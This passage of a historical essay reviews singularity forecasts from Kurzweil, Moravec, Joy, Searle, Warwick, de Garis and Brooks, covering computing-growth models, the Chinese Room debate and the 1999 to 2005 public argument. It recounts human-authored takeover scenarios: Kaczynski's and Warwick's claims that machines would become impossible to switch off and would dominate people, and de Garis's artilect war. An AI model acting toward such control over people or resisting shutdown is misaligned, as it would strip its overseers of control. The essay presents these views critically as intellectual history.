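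*'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, advised readers to take Kurzweil very seriously, but gave the brain's speed as 20 billion calculations a second, a million times too low. Kurzweil thought errors of this size hardly mattered. In a discussion published in 2000, he said that being wrong about the brain by a factor of a thousand would shift his date by nine years, and being wrong by a factor of a million would shift it by seventeen.

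Kurzweil therefore expected the software in 2029, about a decade after the hardware. He agreed with critics of the hardware argument that a fast enough computer would not be intelligent by itself. He expected researchers to copy the brain's methods and, according to the Monitor's summary of the book, to be able to scan a whole brain in detail by 2020 to 2025. That would leave them four to nine years to work out how the scanned brain thinks.

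*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) tightened the schedule further. Kurzweil wrote that the most practical way to record every important detail of the brain would be to send billions of blood-cell-sized robots through its capillaries. He expected this technology by 2030, a year after machines were supposed to be passing the Turing test. As alternatives, he suggested that researchers could slice and scan frozen brains, or train large neural networks to read. He thought computers would be reading on their own by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This last suggestion takes up only a few sentences, but it is much closer to how developers later built language models than anything he wrote about scanning.

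He also explained why a machine that reached the human level would quickly pass it. His company had spent years training one computer on thousands of hours of recordings to recognise continuous speech. Other computers could then download the result in seconds, whereas a person who has learned French cannot pass it on to a friend that way.

### Five technologies

In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil recalled gathering data on information technologies during the 1990s and developing a theory to explain them, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage uses the better methods produced by the previous one. Cells took billions of years to evolve and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Early people took tens of thousands of years to master fire and the wheel, while the World Wide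 Web spread worldwide within a decade.

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every ten years, so progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The total is 20,460 years if each decade counts at the rate reached by its end (ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times). If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Both figures depend on the ten-year doubling, which is hard to check because progress in general has no unit of measurement.

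Computing does have one. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of calculations a second that $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The machines used five technologies:

| Technology | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical parts | The calculating machines of the 1890 US census |
| Relays (switches worked by electromagnets) | British codebreaking machines of the Second World War |
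| Valves, or vacuum tubes | The computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS |
| Separate transistors | The computers of the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits, or chips | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

Moore's law applies only to the last row. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off as the technology nears its limits, by which time another has taken over. Engineers shrank valves until they could not make them any smaller and keep the vacuum inside, and transistors, which need no vacuum, replaced them. The five S-curves joined end to end make one long curve that keeps rising.

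Kurzweil's law is therefore broader than Moore's. It starts decades before the invention of the chip, and it measures computing speed per dollar instead of the number of components, so it includes gains from better design, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished. Kurzweil also applied it to computer memory, DNA sequencing, communications and other fields. Most importantly, he expected it to continue after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen by 2019 at the latest, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. In 1992 he had used the name "Moore's law" for the whole trend since the 1890 census and expected it to last for many decades. By 2001 he accepted that Moore's law would end and expected a sixth technology, three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to continue the trend.

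People often object that exponential growth always runs out of something, as rabbits in Australia ran out of food and space. Kurzweil replied that an evolving technology draws on better tools and human ingenuity, which do not run out in the same way, and that the physical limits on computing were more than a century off. The four past changes in technology support his argument, because they show that the trend did not depend on a single device. But four is a small number on which to base a law, and the past changes do not show that a new technology will always be ready when the old one stalls.

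### Which assumptions give which curve

The essay's mathematics deals with a separate question, since it contains no S-curves and nothing in it ever stalls. Kurzweil let *V* stand for the speed of computing that a fixed sum buys, and *W* for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He made two assumptions:

1. Speed is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *aW*.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, because engineers use computers to design computers, so d*W*/d*t* = *bV*.

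Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *abW*. Knowledge and speed each grow at a rate proportional to their current level, like money at compound interest. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

Across Kurzweil's 49 machines, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His favourite illustration, in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), was the computer he shared as a student at MIT, which filled half a building. About forty years later, a dollar bought a billion times as much computing, and he expected the next billionfold gain to take 25 years.

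To explain the speed-up, Kurzweil added that the world was spending increasing amounts on computers. With *N* as the resources devoted to computing, the equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *bNV*. If *N* also grows exponentially, knowledge grows at a percentage rate that itself grows exponentially. This is double exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil solved this equation wrongly in the essay. His formula amounts to a constant raised to the power *t*², so its growth rate rises only linearly. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, has the correct solution, an exponential of an exponential.

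Moravec (1999) had worked on the same problem two years earlier, with the same symbols, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He considered a case in which both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge, *W*, so total computing power grows as *W*². If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that power, it reaches infinity on a definite date.

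Suppose that in each case knowledge starts at 1 and is growing at 10 per cent a year, and that in the double exponential case resources also grow at 10 per cent a year. Writing exp(*x*) for *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, the three equations give:

| | Exponential | Double exponential | Finite-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of *W* per year | 0.1 × *W* | 0.1 × *W* × exp(0.1*t*) | 0.1 × *W*² |
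| Solution | exp(0.1*t*) | exp(exp(0.1*t*) − 1) | 1 / (1 − 0.1*t*) |
| *W* after 5 years | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| First doubling takes | 6.9 years | 5.3 years | 5 years |
| Second doubling | 6.9 years | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Third doubling | 6.9 years | 2.6 years | 1.25 years |
| Tenth doubling | 6.9 years | 11 months | 3.6 days |
| *W* after 20 years | 7.4 | 595 | None: infinite at year 10 |

In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years, just as they fit into four years in Yudkowsky's version. In the double exponential column, the doublings also get shorter, but more and more gradually, and their total length has no limit, so knowledge becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

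These two columns differ only in what drives the growth in resources. Kurzweil assumed that spending on computers grows independently of knowledge, while Moravec assumed that the number of computers grows with knowledge, so each advance also adds more machines. The results are almost the same after five years, but after ten years Moravec's is infinite.

### From Moore's law to infinity

Moravec's note opens with the bolder assumption that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. For example, if one discovery halves the work a program has to do, another gets twice the computing from the same number of gates (a chip's basic switching circuits), and a third fits twice as many gates into the same space, together they make the computer eight times as fast. Under this assumption, *V* = exp(*W*), and people who add to knowledge at a steady pace produce an ordinary Moore's law without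 any help from computers.

Kurzweil's simplest model also produces an ordinary Moore's law, but only by assuming that computers help design their successors. The past trend alone cannot show whether Kurzweil or Moravec was right, and their models imply very different futures. On Moravec's assumption, once computers do all the research, their speed is *V* = −1/*t*, where *t* is negative before the singularity and zero when it arrives, so speed doubles each time the remaining time halves.

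Moravec thought the most realistic version was a mixture, in which people keep working steadily and computers gradually contribute more. Its solution is *V* = 1/(exp(−*t*) − 1). He scaled away all the units, so the note gives no dates, but we can restore the units by supposing that human effort alone would double computer speed every year. Anyone watching the trend would then have very little warning of the singularity. Seven years before it, computers would be less than 1 per cent faster than human effort alone would have made them. They would be 58 per cent faster seventeen months before it, and about a hundred times faster five days before.

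Moravec later called his starting assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and found the singularity surprisingly hard to remove. It disappeared when speed was proportional to knowledge, as Kurzweil assumed, but returned when speed was proportional to the square of knowledge.

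*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that knowledge, *W*, becomes infinite in finite time if it grows at a rate proportional to *W* raised to any power above 1. With the starting rate used in the table, this takes ten years for a power of 2, a hundred for 1.1 and a thousand for 1.01. A rate proportional to *W*(1 + log *W*) is slightly too slow to reach infinity in finite time and produces a double exponential. The second derivation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* uses an equation of this kind, and Kurzweil interprets the logarithm as the benefit that each part of a network gets from the rest.

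All these equations assume that research does not get harder as knowledge accumulates, an assumption Hanson had disputed in his exchange with Vinge. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, raised the same objection to Moravec's equations in the 1999 mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, and added that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their effort. Someone objected in reply that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Finney's two points apply equally to Kurzweil's model, whose second assumption is that each unit of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge.

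### The curve behind the dates

Kurzweil did not derive his dates from *V* and *W*. He fitted a double exponential to the machines on his chart, and the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys is, in his formula:

10 ^ (6 × 3.4 ^ ((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, $1,000 buys about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The curve passes 20 quadrillion a second, Kurzweil's figure for one brain, late in 2023, so he gave 2023 as the approximate date for a $1,000 machine that matches one brain. Elsewhere in the essay, he kept the book's "around 2020". On the same curve, one cent buys a brain's worth of computing in about 2037, and $1,000 buys as much as ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race, in about 2049.

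The second exponential, which shortens the doubling time, affects the date for the human race more than the date for one brain. In the formula, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to just over fourteen months in 2000, and it keeps falling. If it had stopped falling in 2000, the date for one brain would slip only to about 2028, but the date for the human race would slip from 2049 to about 2068. If computing speed per dollar had doubled only every two years after 2000, the date for one brain would slip to about 2046. Kurzweil also assumed that from 2000 onwards people would use circuits specialised for neural networks, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper for the same number of calculations. On ordinary processors, by his own conversion, the date would be about six years later.

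The chart does not show whether growth is double exponential or would become infinite at a finite date. A curve of the second kind, drawn through Kurzweil's values for 1900, 1950 and 2000, stays within a factor of two of his values for the whole century and becomes infinite around 2040. Kurzweil rejected infinite knowledge because matter and energy appear to be finite. This is a good reason to expect any such curve to slow before it reaches infinity, but it also applies to the later stages of a double exponential.

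Kurzweil wrote that growth would stay finite, so his Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He said it would only seem like a rupture "from our currently limited perspective", and that people would still understand events because they would merge with their machines and become far more intelligent. A double exponential has no point at which a rupture must occur, so the date of the Singularity depends on how much change one counts as a rupture. In the interview, Kurzweil placed it "right before the middle of the 21st century".

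## The public argument over Kurzweil, Joy and robot successors, 1999 to 2002

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Moravec's *Robot* came out at about the same time and brought the idea of robot successors to readers who had never heard of Vinge or the Extropians. According to MSNBC's *When Humans are Obsolete*, these two books and one by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT's Media Lab prompted a symposium at Indiana University in March 1999, subtitled "The End of Humanity?" Some reviewers were friendly. In *Hello, HAL*, a New York Times review of three new books on AI, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1999) liked Kurzweil's best.

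### Searle's Chess Room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was much less friendly when he reviewed Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999. For the sake of argument, he accepted everything Kurzweil had written about the growth of computing power, but he thought it had no bearing on whether a machine could have a mind.

Searle had made his case in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

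In the review, Searle moved the man to a Chess Room, where the symbols stand for positions on a board and the man wins games without knowing what chess is. He thought Deep Blue was in the same situation. It scored possible positions using about 8,000 factors and chose the move with the best score, but the symbols meant something only to its programmers. Searle wrote that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers.

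Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the thing it simulates. He argued that there is no more reason to expect a computer model of the brain to be conscious than to expect a perfect model of the stomach to digest a pizza. Kurzweil had predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would come to believe them. Searle replied that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious".

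He thought consciousness might not require living tissue. Engineers had built artificial hearts once they knew what a heart does, and they might build an artificial brain if they discovered how neurons cause consciousness. But that discovery would have to come from neurobiology, not from faster chips.

Kurzweil's letter appeared in The New York Review of Books on 20 May, with Searle's answer. Kurzweil complained that Searle had ignored his main thesis, that researchers would learn how to organise the computing power by studying the brain in microscopic detail. On the Chinese Room, he argued that the man is only the central processor, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. In the same way, he said, he understood English although none of his neurons did. He wrote that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent" brain, and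 compared it to a well-designed artificial stomach, which really would digest the pizza.

Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" could mean two things. A pocket calculator is equivalent to a person in the answers it gives, but not in having conscious thoughts as it calculates. He also held that the man in the Chinese room cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, and that the whole system cannot either.

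Moravec (1999) also wrote to the editor. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, he guessed that the man in Searle's Chinese room would need 50,000 years to produce each second of intelligent conversation. Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing power implies about three million years, if the man carries out one instruction a second. He thought the understanding was in the changing pattern of symbols on a mountain of paper, and that Searle was mistaken to look for it in the man's head.

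The letters expose a gap in Searle's argument, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack, but they do not show that this particular whole understands anything. The size of the paper mountain will not persuade someone who doubts that it has a mind.

Searle also argued that computation depends on an observer. Mass exists whatever anyone thinks about it, but a piece of paper is money only because people treat it as money, and a chip's changing voltages are arithmetic only because people interpret them that way. Moravec took this argument more seriously than Kurzweil did. He replied that a machine able to attribute beliefs and feelings to others could also attribute them to itself, and would then have an inner life that did not depend on any outside observer.

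But if a mind requires only a suitable interpretation, somebody could in principle interpret the moving particles of a rock as a mind. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had each raised this objection. Moravec accepted the conclusion but said that such interpretations are too complex for anyone to find, so the minds in rocks never affect us. His position is consistent, but many readers will take it as a reason to reject the theory.

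Even if Searle was right on every point, most of the dated forecasts survive:

| Forecast | If Searle is right |
|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer matches the brain's computing power by about 2020 | Unaffected |
| Machines routinely pass the Turing test by 2029 | Unaffected, but passing does not show that a machine understands |
| Robots do people's work for less money | Unaffected |
| Machines become conscious | More computing power is no reason to expect it |
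| People survive by moving their minds into computers | The copy may behave like the person with nobody there to experience anything |

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Searle's argument gives no reason to back either man, but it matters a great deal to anyone planning to be uploaded. It also makes Penrose's worst case, in which unconscious robots replace people, more worrying.

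Searle dismissed the practical consequences too quickly. He compared Deep Blue to a steel robot that could carry a football through any tackle and called both irrelevant to human concerns. A football league can ban such robots, but an employer has little reason to reject a machine that does the accounts cheaply just because it isn't conscious.

### Joy's alarm

Searle and Kurzweil had already argued about this in person in the autumn of 1998, at a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder. Afterwards Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar when Kurzweil came over and the two resumed their dispute. Joy (2000) described the conversation in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April issue of *Wired*. He recalled Kurzweil saying that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle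 objecting that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected, was telling him they were close. Kurzweil also gave him part of his unpublished book to read.

The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until society became too complex for people to run and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. If people did keep control, he argued, a tiny elite would hold it and have no further use for everyone else. Joy learned who had written the passage only when he turned the page. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning.

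Moravec's *Robot* alarmed Joy further. Moravec compared people with the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. In a completely free market, he wrote, competing robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach. He thought governments could tax the robots and support people comfortably, perhaps for a long while, but Joy focused on the prospect of extinction. Joy flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

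Before 1999 Joy had expected Moore's law to hold only until about 2010. Advances in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, persuaded him that it could run for another thirty years. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030, which is twenty doublings at eighteen months each, and thought an intelligent robot would then be possible. He had no theory of how its software would work. He had spent his career struggling to make ordinary programs reliable, and had never felt that he was designing anything intelligent. He saw this difficulty as a reason for more fear, because people who overestimate their ability to design things may also overestimate their ability to control them.

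Joy worried most about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine that can copy itself may spread after a single mistake. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large, protected facilities. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require mainly knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction. Searle's objection did not apply to these dangers, because they don't depend on whether the machines are conscious.

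Joy rejected defensive shields, which he thought would be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop, and escape into space, which would leave most people behind. He thought the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", which meant limiting certain technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and an ethical code for scientists, who would need the courage to report violations. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons and the international convention that followed in 1972. That example is weaker than he made it look, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for about two decades.

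The essay reached far beyond *Wired*'s usual readers. *Rants & Raves* (2000), the magazine's July letters page, reported that members of Congress, President Clinton's inner circle, Nobel laureates and theologians had joined the discussion.

Kurzweil defended Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed that self-replicating technologies were coming and were dangerous, but called it untenable to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology. He argued that engineers in hundreds of unconnected projects were making things smaller, so there was no single programme to cancel. A ban would drive the work underground, leave it to the least responsible people and deny treatments to people with cancer. He also quoted Kaczynski to support the point that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad.

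Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Researchers would agree not to build machines that could replicate in a natural environment. Other machines would have to get instructions from a secure central server each time they made a copy, a design the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture. A terrorist could ignore these rules as easily as a ban on the whole field, so Kurzweil's objection to Joy also applies to his own proposal. But the narrower rules would at least leave honest researchers free to work on defences.

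Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences work. He estimated that the harm they did was less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because a wrecked computer, unlike a plague victim, can be restored from a backup. Kurzweil anticipated this objection and replied that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. That is plausible, but the response might still come too late.

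Others questioned Joy's foresight. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued that if nobody can settle whether cars have been good or bad for society, even with decades of hindsight, nobody can decide in advance which technologies to forgo. In the passages reproduced in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he also denied that faster chips would make machines any smarter. Max More (2000), in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, accused Joy of ignoring the people who had been thinking about these dangers for years. Gilder, whose conference had started the debate, co-wrote an attack on Joy in The American Spectator the following March. According to Foresight Institute's *Issues raised by Bill Joy still being debated*, the magazine presented Joy as a man who wanted to call the police on science.

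John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, wrote the most thoughtful reply. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Neither group had allowed for the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties that greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power. Opponents of genetically modified food were slowing that technology in a similar way in 2000. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", taking one real step and treating the enormous ones after it as trivial. One of their examples was Joy's leap from peptides, small molecules that can copy themselves, to a "robot species".

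Brown and Duguid were right that Joy had left society out of his forecast. Their nuclear example helps them less, because a power station is large, expensive and easy to picket, and Joy's point was that the new technologies would not be. Their reassurance about robots has also held up poorly. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning, language and common sense, and that robots could not learn in any significant way. AI systems now learn to hold conversations and write software, so the delay they were counting on is mostly over.

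### The Stanford symposium

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought the main figures together at Stanford on 1 April 2000 to discuss the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Engelbart (2000) passed on the announcement in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. In it, the organisers described the scenarios in Kurzweil's and Moravec's books as surrealistic and often shocking but insisted that the two men were not crackpots. The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the astronomer Frank Drake and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming, joined them for the panel. In Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee estimated the audience at 700 to 800.

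None of the speakers doubted that intelligent machines were possible, but they disagreed about when such machines would arrive and whether anyone should try to stop them. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* reports that Hofstadter admitted he had invited no serious doubters, so the speakers' agreement tells us little about expert opinion.

Kurzweil repeated his forecasts for computing power and added that something like Moore's law applied to software. When Holland asked about this, Kurzweil mentioned only better programming tools.

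Holland thought software was the weak point. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Holland doubted that the effectiveness of programs was doubling anywhere near every eighteen months, and he said that a lizard faces much more complicated problems than a chess or Go player. Moravec had argued much the same about animals for years, but he expected faster computers and commercial robots to solve those problems. Holland thought more hardware would help little without a much better theory of intelligence. He compared AI with fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without producing a practical reactor.

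Koza contributed measurements from his own programs, which start from random designs, keep those that work best and recombine them over many generations. He put the brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's, and called that many operations a "brain-second". His programs began to produce results comparable with human work when he used between one and three brain-seconds of computing on a problem. A 1,000-MIPS computer takes nearly twelve days to perform one brain-second.

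Koza was measuring the computation needed to find a design, and anyone can copy the result almost for free, as Kurzweil had found with speech recognition. The amount of computation behind each small feat of design therefore doesn't necessarily mean that human-level AI is a long way off. Finding designs did turn out to take a huge amount of computation. Training the largest AI models takes more than 10²⁵ operations, which a brain running at Koza's estimated speed would need over 300 years to perform. Koza was right that finding designs would take most of the computation, but this was an obstacle only until companies had enough hardware and money.

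Moravec described a more modest path in his talk, according to a transcript titled *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. Companies had tried to sell cleaning robots in the 1980s, but a specialist had to map every room for them, and it was cheaper to pay somebody the minimum wage to push the machine. Research robots could now find their way along hallways for about a day before getting lost or stuck. Moravec expected three-dimensional maps to extend that to months. He predicted that factory vehicles would use these maps within five years, and that before 2010 so would a vacuum cleaner that explored its owner's house and then looked after itself. The vacuum cleaner would need 1,000 MIPS, which he equated with a guppy. His four generations of general-purpose robots would follow over thirty or forty years, with the first perhaps as soon as 2010.

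He put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero" because, as Joy himself had argued, they needed no special materials. He also argued that companies that automated even slightly better would grow at the expense of the rest. If someone engineered a disease, he thought a thousand times as many people would work on the cure as had worked on the germ. Even so, they would need time to find a cure, and the disease might spread widely before they did.

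Merkle and Joy argued about nanotechnology for much of the afternoon. Merkle said that stopping research would leave people ignorant of the real dangers, that the wrong people would get the technology anyway, and that it could save lives. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software. According to an attendee who sympathised with Joy, Kurzweil conceded about half an hour later that completely unrestrained development was probably naive.

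In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Kelly recounts how he answered Hofstadter's question by examining it word by word. He expected many kinds of machine intelligence, each suited to its own tasks, and none that would replace people altogether. He accepted Moravec's idea of robots as children, but wanted people to train them to be good citizens before letting them go.

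Hofstadter, who organised the day, had framed its topic as an open question. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces an interview from more than twenty years later in which he said that progress in AI was overturning everything he used to believe, and that he found it terrifying.

### Warwick, de Garis and Brooks

Moravec expected robots to inherit the Earth more or less peacefully, but Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University, expected them to enslave people. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) reasoned that people dominate other animals only because they are more intelligent, so more intelligent machines will dominate people. He told readers to prepare for human farms, and perhaps human pets. He also argued that people would depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off. An army that turned off its automated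 weapons would be defenceless, he reasoned, and turning off the internet was already impossible.

Warwick published the article to accompany his book *March of the Machines* (1997). According to the publisher's description, he had built robots with the brain power of a wasp, would soon build one to match a cat, and might match a human being in ten years. He also wanted a treaty to stop such machines from proliferating. Tech Monitor reported that he predicted human-level robots in fifteen years at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. His robots were seven small wheeled machines that avoided obstacles, looked for a charging point and could follow one another in a line. Both deadlines passed without a robot of human intelligence.

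Warwick's colleagues had varied opinions of his argument. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of a revised edition of his book for the journal *Kybernetes*, was broadly sympathetic but criticized the argument as circular, because Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate. This makes it true by definition that more intelligent machines will dominate. Andrew also thought that rebel machines would face people working with loyal machines, not people alone, which makes a takeover less likely. He concluded that Warwick was "jumping the gun" about a deliberate takeover, but that people might well use intelligent machines to bring disaster on themselves.

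The committee of Britain's largest AI society was harsher when the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas lectures for children in 2000. Writing for the committee in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) called him a "masterful self-publicist" and denied that he spoke for the field. Warwick had had a microchip put under his skin and called himself a cyborg, and Colton remarked that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have done the same job. The society invented the word "computologers" for people who exploit computer science as astrologers exploit astronomy, and applied it to Penrose as well. According to Times Higher Education, the Royal Institution received 28 complaints, some suspiciously alike, and defended Warwick as a respected academic and a good communicator. Warwick said the lectures were about exciting children.

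Colton wrote that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's predictions, which was probably true, but he cited no survey. He added that the society's members refrained from long-term predictions to discourage people like Warwick. This policy is unlikely to have worked, because it left the public to hear such predictions mainly from the people the society objected to.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher, predicted a war between humans over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He thought artilects might eventually be a trillion trillion times as capable as people. The war would be between "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects as a kind of destiny, and "Terrans", who would fear extinction and be willing to kill the Cosmists to prevent it. He expected it in the second half of the twenty-first century, and he estimated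 billions of deaths by extrapolating the growth in death tolls from earlier wars to future weapons. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, although he said the prospect horrified him. He developed the idea in talks and essays before publishing it in 2005 as *The Artilect War*.

In Kyoto during the 1990s, de Garis helped to found evolvable hardware, a field in which engineers let programmable circuits evolve instead of designing them. His most ambitious project was an artificial brain of about 75 million simulated neurons to control a robot kitten. He moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001 before the project was finished. Few AI researchers took up his forecast of war. The forecast's weakest part is its assumption that people would divide into two camps willing to kill billions, since most political disputes over technology end in regulation, compromise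 or one side losing interest.

Rodney Brooks, the director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, answered the whole group in *Flesh and Machines* (2002). That year his company, iRobot, began selling the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that worked without the map Moravec had thought essential. Brooks agreed that people are machines and that intelligent robots are possible in principle. But he suspected that researchers' models of living things were missing some important idea, and that more computing power would not supply it.

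Brooks rejected the idea of a robot takeover because he did not expect people and robots to remain separate. Deaf people already had cochlear implants, which connect electronics directly to the auditory nerve, and researchers were working on implants for the blind and the paralysed. Brooks expected healthy people to want similar devices later, to improve their memories or connect them to the internet. By the time robots were clever enough to be a threat, he thought, people would have put the same technology into their own bodies and would stay ahead of them. Hillis had given Joy a similar answer over dinner. Kurzweil also expected a merger, but Brooks did not expect it to bring a singularity or allow people to live forever as software.

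This is a good reply to de Garis, because it is hard to fight a war over a line that most people have already partly crossed. It is less convincing as a promise that people will stay ahead of machines. Developers can copy a better program to a million computers overnight, while each brain implant requires surgery and years of trials. By 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, but brain implants were still mainly medical devices for people with disabilities.

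## The Singularity Is Near and the case against its curves, 2005 to 2016

Brooks and Kurzweil both expected people to merge gradually with their machines, but only Kurzweil thought a singularity would follow. He published his longest argument for it, *The Singularity Is Near*, in September 2005. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. Between those years, robots the size of blood cells would connect people's brains to computers, and the machine part of each person's thinking would outgrow the biological part. Unlike Moravec, who had expected people to leave the world to their machine heirs, Kurzweil expected people to become those heirs themselves. He wrote that in the 2040s "ours will still be a human civilization".

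In a question-and-answer piece about the book, Kurzweil called the merger "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which would begin when machine intelligence was redesigning itself too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, called it a good book but complained that Kurzweil gave detailed defences against engineered germs and nanotechnology while offering no comparable defence against AI. Kurzweil's main answer on AI was that it would develop within human society and reflect human values, which is more a hope about the people who build it than a defence.

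### Why 2045 and not 2029

Good's argument suggests that an intelligence explosion should follow soon after the first human-level machine, but Kurzweil left a gap of sixteen years. His reason was quantity, since a machine that matches one person adds little to a world of billions. He therefore compared the computing power that the world would manufacture each year with the power of all human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation from passages scattered through the book:

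1. Imitating one brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations a second (half his earlier figure). Ten billion people make 10²⁶.
2. By 2030 the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, up from a little over $100 billion in 2005. That is a billion purchases of $1,000 each.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Each year's new computers then add 10²⁶, as much as all human brains together.
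4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. Each year's new computers add 10³⁵, or a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil wrote that the early 2030s would not yet bring "a profound expansion of our intelligence", but that the billionfold margin of the 2040s would. AI Impacts found no reason to set the threshold at a billion. Adding another humanity's worth of thinking every year already sounds disruptive, so the billionfold margin works better as a guide to the latest date by which disruption would come than as a prediction of when it will.

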